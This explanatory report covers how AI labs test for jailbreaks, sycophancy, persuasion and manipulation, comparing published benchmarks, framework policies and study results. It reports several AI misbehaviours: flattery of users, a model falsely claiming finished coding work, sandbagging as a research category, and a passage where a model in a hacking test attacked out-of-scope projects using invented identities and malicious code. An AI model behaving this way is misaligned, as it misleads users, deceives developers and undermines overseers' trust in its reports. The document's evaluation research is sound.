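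Scoring discoverability creates a different problem, because a technique becomes more severe under the scale when a researcher publishes it. That may describe the danger correctly, but it could tempt a frustrated researcher to publish, much as the CVE rules can when a supplier refuses to assign an identifier.

Resilient Cyber's main concern is context. The same jailbreak matters much more in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot, and the four scores don't capture this. Software security had a similar experience with CVSS, which rates a flaw's severity without considering whether attackers are using it or whether an organization has exposed the affected system. Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer to see the work join existing efforts such as the AI Vulnerability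 Scoring System from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. (The article's author is a founding member of that project.)

For now, Anthropic wants to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, with immediate action for the worst jailbreaks. It has also opened a program on the bounty platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It announced the program as a way to have reports reviewed and didn't mention payment.

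The draft covers only cybersecurity and would be hard to extend to some of the other things that models refuse. For example, a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write racist jokes provides no capability gain, because anyone can already write or find such jokes. It would therefore be rated merely informational, even if it worked every time. Some people would find that reasonable, but others would object that it's harmful for a company's product to insult people, whatever else is available online, and more careful scoring wouldn't change their minds.

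## How did sycophancy come to be tested, and do the tests agree?

Researchers published tests for sycophancy more than two years before OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes two early sets of tests. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues wrote questions in which a user states a view, for example on politics or philosophy, and counted how often a model chose the matching answer. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested whether models drop a correct answer when the user questions it, and whether they rate a poem or an argument more highly when the user claims to like it or to have written it.

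Both sets were public, as Georgetown Law points out, so OpenAI could have run them before the launch. They might not have caught everything, because the update also fueled users' anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, which is different from repeating their opinions. But the 2023 work also found that models trained to predict what people prefer sometimes favored a well-written answer that confirmed a misconception over an accurate one. That warning applied directly to an update trained partly on users' clicks.

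### What OpenAI knew, tested and decided

By OpenAI's account, its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to be a firm sounding board for users' ideas and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI also believed that its main reward signal in training had been keeping sycophancy down, and that the changes in the update, including the clicks, had weakened that signal's influence.

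Nobody turned this knowledge into a test for the release. OpenAI didn't specifically ask the experts who tested the model by hand to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track overall progress than to block releases. It might well have treated a bad sycophancy score as something to improve in a later release.

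OpenAI trusted its good test scores and trial users' approval over its experts' unease. But the trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it tracked clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. A flattering model could do well on all three, since people enjoy flattery.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model). On Monday, it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

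OpenAI had two standards for a good model, what users liked in the moment and what it had promised them in the Model Spec, and had measured the first much better. Given the Model Spec, this explains the missing test better than doubt about whether flattery is a defect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

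OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch approval process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release. Such problems could block a release even if the only evidence was a rough measure or testers' impressions, and even if trial users were happy. Under that policy, the testers' unease in April could have been enough to stop the update.

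### The scores that followed

Three months later, OpenAI published sycophancy scores in its GPT-5 system card. It tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could prompt a bad response. It also checked a random sample of replies to real users in early trials.

| Model | Score on fixed messages (lower is better) | Change in how common sycophancy was in live traffic, compared with GPT-4o |
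|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | Down 69% for free users and 75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | Not reported |

The fast model, gpt-5-main, scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on the fixed messages, which is close to the falls measured in live traffic. This is some evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the test set.

However, the live results show only relative changes. A 69% fall could mean that sycophantic replies went from 10% of all replies to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not the withdrawn April version, so the scores don't show how bad the April update was. OpenAI also didn't explain in its results what counted as a sycophantic reply.

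OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes the published scores harder to interpret. If the same grading method produced both the reward and those scores, GPT-5 may have partly learned to avoid whatever that method detected.

Testing has since spread to a related behavior, emotional dependence on a chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI was still asking clinicians how to define and measure it. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model did better than its predecessor on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. But it warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. This makes it hard for outsiders to track a behavior over several generations of models.

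*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports absolute rates of sycophancy for a model from a different company, Anthropic. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automated classifier then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

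| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behavior |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |

People challenged Claude in 21% of conversations about relationship advice, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. The challenges seem to have swayed Claude, since its sycophancy rate was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic wrote practice scenarios based on these patterns and used them to train its next models. In a later test on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

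For that test, Anthropic gave the models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each model had to treat the earlier replies as its own, which made it harder to change course. The results are therefore useful for comparing models, but they can't be compared with the 9% from ordinary conversations. Anthropic also acknowledged it couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

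The figure for spirituality is the hardest to interpret because the classifier tested for frankness and a willingness to push back, and people disagree about whether a chatbot should challenge spiritual beliefs. For example, a user might say that a run of coincidences is a sign from her late mother and ask whether she should move home. A grader more deferential to faith might have reported a much lower rate. The classifier was also a Claude model, and staff checked only a small part of its output by hand.

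A model that disagreed with everyone could get a perfect score on a sycophancy test, so it helps to measure the opposite fault too. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

### What the testers are counting

For factual questions, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give an exact definition. If *c* is the user's claim, *y* is the model's answer and *t* is the true answer, then:

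- *Sycophantic agreement* means that *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *t*. The model repeats a false claim.
- *Genuine agreement* means that *y* = *c* and *c* = *t*. The model repeats a true one.

If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, Vennemeyer and colleagues count the agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the correct answer, 6, when nobody suggests an answer. Otherwise they might mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They count praise separately, so "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise whether the user's sum is right or wrong.

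They then examined whether these behaviors have a common cause inside the model. For each behavior, they averaged the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, over examples that showed the behavior, then subtracted the average over examples that didn't. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes should produce more of the behavior.

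In Qwen3-30B, an open model, pushing along the direction for sycophantic agreement made it repeat more false claims but barely changed its genuine agreement or its praise. Genuine agreement and praise could also be turned up or down mostly on their own, and two smaller models gave similar results. A developer could therefore train a model to stop accepting false sums and find that it still flatters people. Most of the examples were arithmetic or simple facts with compliments added, but Vennemeyer and colleagues also found the separation in freer, multi-turn conversations.

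Many questions people ask chatbots have no true answer to check the response against. For these cases, Myra Cheng and colleagues defined *social sycophancy* as excessively preserving a user's positive self-image. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) explains that this includes affirming the user's feelings, taking their side in a moral conflict, accepting the way they frame a problem, hedging, and avoiding direct recommendations. Cheng's group found that models did all of these things substantially more than people did.

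Another approach is to ask whether the model gives the user's opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence. The main definitions lead to quite different tests:

| Definition of sycophancy | Example | What a test of it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing a false claim | The model agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 | It misses flattery in an accurate answer |
| Praise | "You are brilliant" | It may count praise that the user deserves |
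| Changing an answer under pressure | The model drops a correct answer after "Are you sure?" | It misses a model that agrees from the start |
| Protecting the user's self-image | The model says that ignoring a friend's calls was understandable | It may count support that is justified |
| Updating more than the evidence warrants | The model trusts "I believe" more than "Sam believes" | It misses praise and tone |

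People who read a conversation may have yet another idea of sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues asked 877 people to read exchanges between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behavior. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Readers tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, though the study's scale treats both as parts of sycophancy.

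In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a response sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model moves toward it, and the response becomes less sound as a result. A response can be less sound because it omits a needed correction or overstates certainty, even if nothing in it is false. Politeness, warmth and empathy don't count on their own, and mere excitement wouldn't either.

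Suppose someone shares a sound plan for paying off a debt, and the model replies "I love this!" before giving accurate advice. The excitement would raise the reply's sycophancy score on Rehani's scale, but the reply isn't sycophantic under Li's rule.

### One model, three scores

An invented example shows how much the definition can matter. Suppose a tester collects 100 conversations. The user makes a false claim in 30 of them, a true claim in 50, and in the other 20 offers an opinion, such as "I was right to skip my cousin's wedding." The tester also asks a group of people about the opinions, and they affirm 40% of them. Model A and Model B then answer all 100 conversations.

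| | Number of conversations | Model A agrees in | Model B agrees in |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is wrong | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| User is right | 50 | 45 | 48 |
| User offers an opinion | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| **Plain agreement** | 100 | 70% | 70% |
| **Agreement with false claims** | 30 | 50% | 20% |
| **Excess validation of opinions** | 20 | 10 points | 40 points |

Model A agrees in 15 + 45 + 10 = 70 conversations, so it scores 70% on plain agreement, but in 45 of those conversations the user was right. On false claims alone, it agrees in 15 of 30, or 50%. It affirms 10 of the 20 opinions, or 50%. People would have affirmed 40%, so its excess validation is 10 percentage points.

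Model B ties with Model A on plain agreement, does much better on false claims and much worse on opinions. A company could honestly advertise either model as the less sycophantic one by choosing which test to cite.

Smaller choices also affect the results. If Model A hadn't known the right answer to five of the false claims and had agreed with all five, Vennemeyer's rule would remove them, and the model's score would fall to 10 out of 25, or 40%. The comparison with people is even more sensitive to the tester's choices. If the tester had asked the users' close friends, who might have affirmed 60% of the opinions, Model A would have scored 10 points below the human rate and looked too harsh. The dispute over how supportive a chatbot should be would then have become one about which people to compare it with.

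### When is it rational to agree?

A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. If you tell a chatbot that you think your landlord will renew your lease, it should probably take that seriously, because you have met your landlord. A test that counts every move toward the user's view as sycophancy would penalize a model for using that evidence.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate sensible updating from deference. They ask a model for several probabilities, including how likely an outcome is before it sees some evidence, and how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, then gives the probability that the model should reach after seeing the evidence:

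P(outcome given evidence) = P(evidence given outcome) × P(outcome) ÷ P(evidence)

For example, a model might estimate a 40% chance that a negotiation ends in a deal. One side then asks for a draft contract, which the model estimates would happen 60% of the time if a deal were coming and 30% of the time if not. The overall chance of such a request is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the model should raise its estimate to 0.24 ÷ 0.42, or about 57%.

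Atwell and colleagues then ask for the updated probability in three ways: with no opinion attached, with a named stranger predicting a deal ("Sam believes") and with the user predicting one ("I believe"). Suppose the model answers 57%, 60% and 75%. It treats Sam's opinion as weak evidence, which may be fair. But when the opinion is the user's instead of Sam's, the odds of a deal double from 1.5:1 to 3:1. Atwell and colleagues count that difference as sycophancy and measure it as the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 0.69.

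They applied the method to predictions about how conversations would end, moral judgments, and judgments of what is acceptable in different cultures. All six untuned models for which they reported this measure gave extra weight to the user. The effect was small in Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.069, which would move an estimate of 50% to about 52%. The effect in the smallest Llama model was 1.163, which would move the same estimate to about 76%.

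The control with the stranger changes the comparison between models a great deal:

| Model | Shift from no opinion to the user's opinion | Extra shift because the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.551 | 0.624 |

An ordinary sycophancy test compares a model's answers to a question with and without the user's opinion, and GPT-4o mini and Llama score fairly similarly on it. But most of GPT-4o mini's shift toward the opinion would have happened whoever held it, while Llama shifted only when the opinion was the user's. By Atwell's measure, Llama was about eight times as sycophantic as GPT-4o mini.

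The control isn't perfect, because users often know more about their own affairs than Sam does. Some of the extra weight that Atwell's group calls sycophancy could therefore be justified, especially in real conversations about the user's own life.

Deference can also make a model more accurate by accident. Adding the user's opinion increased GPT-4o mini's error by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the model had reacted too strongly to the evidence, and reduced the error by about as much when it had reacted too weakly. Atwell and colleagues reasonably refuse to call this reduction an improvement in reasoning, since the model was right for the wrong reason, but a tester who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the sycophancy had helped.

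### Do the tests give the same ranking?

Naveed and Fain compared several published tests on four versions of a single model, GPT-5.4-mini. One version kept its default behavior. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, a "soft" sycophant to be supportive and criticize gently, and a "hard" sycophant to agree even when the user was wrong. All four did about equally well on general-knowledge questions with no user opinion attached, so the instructions hadn't made any of them less knowledgeable.

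| What the test recorded | Objective | Default | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Replies that validated the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Quarrels in which it told both sides they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
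| Feedback that was warmer when the user liked the work (ties excluded) | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

The tests mostly rank the versions in the same order, and the objective version is always the least sycophantic. The gaps between versions vary by test. The soft and hard sycophants validated users equally often, but the hard one was far more likely to abandon a correct answer. When giving feedback on users' work, the default version was slightly more swayed than either sycophant.

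Agreement was also easy to get here because the instructions were meant to raise or lower several kinds of sycophancy together in the same underlying model. Companies train their models in different ways and may reduce one kind without changing another, which Vennemeyer's results suggest is possible. Rankings of competing products could therefore disagree more than these rankings did.

The results also depend on what the model knows about the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 prompts. They counted only *inappropriate* agreement, where the model should have corrected or questioned the user. When the models had no personal information about the user, the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the average rate by about 7 percentage points.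 The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini.

Many chatbots now remember things about their users, so a test in a blank conversation may understate how much they flatter returning users. This experiment used artificial profiles and prompts, so the 7-point increase isn't an estimate for real use. But the increase appeared in all 14 models, and someone else's profile had little effect.

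Bhattacharjee and colleagues also treat faith differently than Anthropic's classifier does. They give religious and value-based claims their own label because they think it is inappropriate to ask for empirical proof of them. A conversation about a sign from a dead parent might therefore pass their test but fail Anthropic's.

### The case for an agreeable model

Many people choose agreeable chatbots. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than other participants to feel that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging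 chatbot tended to value its objective advice.

Critics of sycophancy can be too quick to dismiss the real benefit of being understood. Someone who has just been through a breakup may need comfort more than a list of their mistakes. In another experiment in the same paper, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher for emotional support and for recognizing their strengths, and no worse for practical information.

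An honest model can also come across as rude. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day workweek with one of four versions of a model. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version 3.66 for respect on average, and the hard sycophant 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, and trusted it less than the default. Naveed and Fain had instructed it to be respectful, but couldn't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or the way it contradicted them.

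If the problem is mostly manner, developers could fix it without making models agree more. The same experiment provides some support for this, since neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the default. But Rehani and colleagues found a consistent link between how sycophantic a chatbot seemed and how empathetic it seemed, so it may be difficult to reduce one without the other.

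People's preference for agreement also seems to depend on how researchers ask. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though ties were the most common result. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

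The collections diverged when users made false claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers they have requested, people favored agreement by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values, they slightly favored the less agreeable answers, by 2.3 points. This weakens the claim that users simply want flattery, but it suggests that a company could get either result by choosing where to collect its feedback.

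Another defense of agreeableness is that people differ, and each should be able to choose. OpenAI made a version of this argument after the April episode, when it pointed out that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users and promised to let people choose among several. That would respect someone who wants encouragement with a first novel, but it would do less for someone in a delusional episode, who might well choose the model that agrees with them.

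### What agreeable models do to people

The case for treating sycophancy as a defect is stronger if it harms people who enjoy it. In the 1,604-person experiment on personal conflicts, flattery in brief exchanges left users less willing to make peace, which is evidence of such harm. The longest experiment here, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, lasted three weeks. Researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

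People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral chatbot, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They didn't spend less time with other people, and the researchers found no gain in intellectual humility or in how well people felt understood by others.

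The fall in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed that measure in advance as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. Their explanation is plausible, though. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between how well people felt understood by a machine and by the people they knew, which statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect. In a shorter experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

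In another experiment by the same team, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't directly contradict the 1,604-person result, because the researchers measured different things, but it makes the harm look less general.

Naveed and Fain also found few differences in what people ended up thinking or writing. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default, which could be good or bad depending on whether they had been overconfident. In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the objective version added more words than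 those who used the soft sycophant, but the finished emails were about equally good.

These were short discussions and easy emails, so they provide little evidence about someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. An experimenter can't ethically assign people to a chatbot that encourages them to stop. The most serious reports of harm from the April update concern situations like this, which are hard to test on people, so researchers have to rely on tests of the model's replies.

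## What happened to persuasion tests when labs disagreed about the risk?

In 2025, two large AI developers made opposite decisions about whether persuasion belonged in their policies on the most severe risks. On April 15, OpenAI removed it from the dangers covered by its main safety framework. On September 22, Google DeepMind added a related danger, harmful manipulation, to its own framework. These policies determine which tests a company commits to running before it releases a model.

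OpenAI already had tests for persuasion and was publishing the scores, but it had no release test for sycophancy until a bad update embarrassed the company.

### Con artists and codewords

Less than seven weeks before its April decision, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for GPT-4.5 with the results of two persuasion tests. In both, the model being tested talked to GPT-4o, which played the victim.

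In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to get some of GPT-4o's money. GPT-4o is told that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 of these conversations for each model. In MakeMeSay, the tested model gets a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to make GPT-4o say it. The tested model wins only if GPT-4o says the codeword first and can't identify it after being told about the game.

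| | MakeMePay | MakeMeSay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Got a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate | Won 72% of games, the highest rate |
| Deep research, OpenAI's research agent (without web browsing) | Took 21% of the available money, the highest share | Won 24% of games, fewer than GPT-4o |

GPT-4.5 got paid most often, partly because it often asked for only $2 or $3. At $3 each, 570 payments would total $1,710, less than 2% of the $100,000 available. Deep research was paid less often but collected about $21,000, so the ranking of the two models depends on whether you count payments or dollars. Deep research also looks poor at manipulation in the codeword game.

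Using GPT-4o as the victim every time makes the models easy to compare, but the scores partly depend on how easily GPT-4o is fooled. A person with a real $100 might be harder or easier to fool.

OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's persuasion risk as "medium", on a scale from low to critical. It had given its earlier o1 model the same rating, after finding that o1's arguments were about as persuasive as human-written ones but no better than those of top human writers. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI's policy at the time was not to release any model above medium risk, so a rating one level higher would have stopped a launch.

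OpenAI already doubted that its tests captured the real danger, and wrote in the GPT-4.5 system card that it was reconsidering its approach. Real-world persuasion, it explained, also depends on how people personalize, spread and repeat content. The influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and there is little of either in a single conversation about an imaginary $100.

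### The five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version that dropped persuasion, has a list of "Tracked Categories". These are the capabilities that OpenAI measures for each major release and prepares safeguards against. A capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
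3. **Severe:** There is a plausible scenario in which the harm is severe.
4. **Net new:** Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

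OpenAI wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't say which criteria they failed, and a case can be made on either side of each:

| Criterion | Why persuasion might fail | Why it might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Many steps separate a persuasive chatbot from thousands of deaths | Propaganda has contributed to mass violence before |
| Measurable | Short tests may reveal little about influence over months | Researchers can measure changes in people's beliefs and choices |
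| Severe | A manipulated election is not in itself a death toll or a financial loss | It could lead to either |
| Net new | Propagandists and con artists managed without AI in 2021 | Nobody could then afford a tailored conversation with each of millions of people |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People can change their minds again, and societies can respond | People who have been convinced may resist correction |

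In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long critique, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that only the fifth criterion could technically explain the exclusion of persuasion, and he thought applying it was a mistake. He argued that the harm from a sufficiently persuasive model would be slow and in theory reversible, but that nobody would reverse it, because the people the model had convinced would see nothing to fix and might stop others from fixing it.

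The third criterion seems at least as likely an explanation, because OpenAI referred to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence that excluded persuasion. That definition covers only casualties and economic damage, so a corrupted election doesn't qualify in itself, however well anyone measures it, even if some people consider it a catastrophe.

### Measuring before tracking

The second criterion could be circular. OpenAI commits to regularly measuring the capabilities it tracks, but it tracks a capability only if good tests can be built. If nobody knows how to test for a risk, it stays untracked, so the framework gives OpenAI no reason to develop a test, and the risk may still be untestable at the next review.

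The criterion is still reasonable, because OpenAI can't enforce a threshold without a way to tell when a model has crossed it, and a weak test can give false comfort. GPT-4.5's "medium" rating was a little like this, since it relied on tests that OpenAI itself thought missed much of the problem.

OpenAI also has a way to study capabilities that don't yet meet the five criteria. Its "Research Categories" cover those that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop scenarios and better tests for them, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. One of these categories is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

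Nuclear and radiological weapons are another Research Category, although OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. Persuasion is surely easier to study, and OpenAI had published persuasion scores only weeks earlier, yet it left persuasion out of the Research Categories too. So difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI either thought persuasion couldn't cause severe enough harm or thought the work belonged elsewhere.

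### The argument over the removal

OpenAI's statements give some support to the second explanation. OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, it also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and cited its support for state laws on labeling the origin of AI content.

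This argument is reasonable for some kinds of persuasion. A paragraph praising a candidate is harmless when one supporter posts it but harmful when a thousand fake accounts do. The words are the same, so a test of the model before release can't distinguish the two cases, but an investigator who can see the accounts might.

A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, also found the change reasonable. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and was a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than a model helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn mention a study in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. A model that is good at this would score well on a persuasion test, and many people would want it to have this ability.

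But OpenAI's argument is weaker for harm within a conversation. A label on an AI-generated video doesn't help someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and gradually comes to believe what it says. AI ethics researcher Courtney Radsch told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and those living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would miss most of these cases unless they added up to thousands of serious injuries.

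Misuse investigations also start after release, when people are already using the model. A test can give a useful warning without covering every step that leads to harm. OpenAI tests for biological weapons risk before release, even though that risk, too, depends on much that a model test can't measure, such as laboratory space and materials.

Some critics suspected worse motives. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies dropped risks just as their models approached them. GPT-4.5 had just set OpenAI's record on both tests, which fits her concern. However, the same update allowed OpenAI to release "high" risk models if they had sufficient safeguards. Keeping persuasion on the list would therefore no longer have blocked a very persuasive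 model outright, though OpenAI would have had to build and justify the safeguards.

### Did OpenAI stop testing, or stop publishing?

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before releasing them. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it would continue to study its models' persuasive capabilities. Both can be true, because OpenAI could study persuasion without using the research in its release decisions, as it was doing with emotional reliance in April 2025.

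OpenAI promises to publish capability results for each Tracked Category with its major releases, but persuasion is no longer one of those categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives ratings for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and self-improvement. It has no persuasion rating to compare with GPT-4.5's "medium", because the framework no longer includes one. If OpenAI still runs MakeMePay on its new models but keeps the scores private, outsiders can't tell. They could run the test themselves, since it is open source, but only on models OpenAI has already released.

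Persuasion appears in later system cards in other forms. Before the release of GPT-5, Microsoft's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tested the model in 18 areas of harm, including persuasion. The team ran almost a million automated conversations as well as manual tests. But OpenAI's summary groups persuasion with cyberattacks, weapons and several other dangers, and reports that the model was safer than o3 across the group as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-5 had become more persuasive.

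OpenAI reported how often GPT-6 Astra misled users about its own work, for example by claiming to have finished something it hadn't. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this about four times as often in coding tasks that OpenAI had chosen to tempt the models into dishonesty. This is a useful measure of deception but not of persuasion, because a model can be honest about its code and still be very good at persuading people.

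The UK AI Security Institute observed manipulation in a test that counted attacks outside the permitted scope and was not designed to measure persuasiveness. It gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulated environment, and the model sometimes attacked simulated open-source projects that were outside the task. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive the developers, and making honest contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. The results show why persuasion is hard to separate from the risks that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI acknowledged the overlap in its 2025 framework, where the Research Category for long-running autonomous action includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into helping an attack.

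### Back on the list, without a test

OpenAI later put manipulation into a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. The threshold for severe harm is also much lower than in the first policy, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

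This might have brought the tests back, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other three risks and sets out three tiers of capability for each, but has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing models beforehand.

The law seems to have led OpenAI to name the risk, but lowering the bar for severe harm wasn't enough to produce a threshold. That is evidence that the definition of severe harm wasn't the only obstacle. After the definition changed, OpenAI still doubted whether testing the model was the right approach.

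### Google's threshold

Google's framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0, which added a level for harmful manipulation. This level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", where the misuse could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

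This wording excludes a model that gets one person to buy the wrong vacuum cleaner, because the change has to be systematic and the stakes high. The level also concerns people who misuse a model, so a chatbot that manipulates its users without anyone intending it to would fit less easily.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps manipulation as one of three areas of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Google summarizes the risk as highly manipulative models "potentially being misused in ways that could reasonably result in large scale harm". Version 3.1 also adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels" to catch less extreme dangers earlier. Google set these for weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for manipulation. A model could therefore become considerably more manipulative without reaching any level that requires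 a response.

Including manipulation obliges Google to test models for it. Before Google first releases a new frontier model to the public, it has to assess how close the model is to each critical level, using what it calls early warning evaluations.

| | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Google's framework, versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
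| Is persuasion or manipulation included? | No | Yes, as a systemic risk | Yes, as a type of misuse |
| Is there a capability threshold for it? | No | No | Yes |
| How does the company plan to detect the risk? | Misuse investigations and separate research | Mainly monitoring after release | Tests before release, plus monitoring |

### Testing manipulation on people

In March 2026, Google described how it had been developing such tests in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which reported nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. Unlike OpenAI's con-artist game, these studies had human targets.

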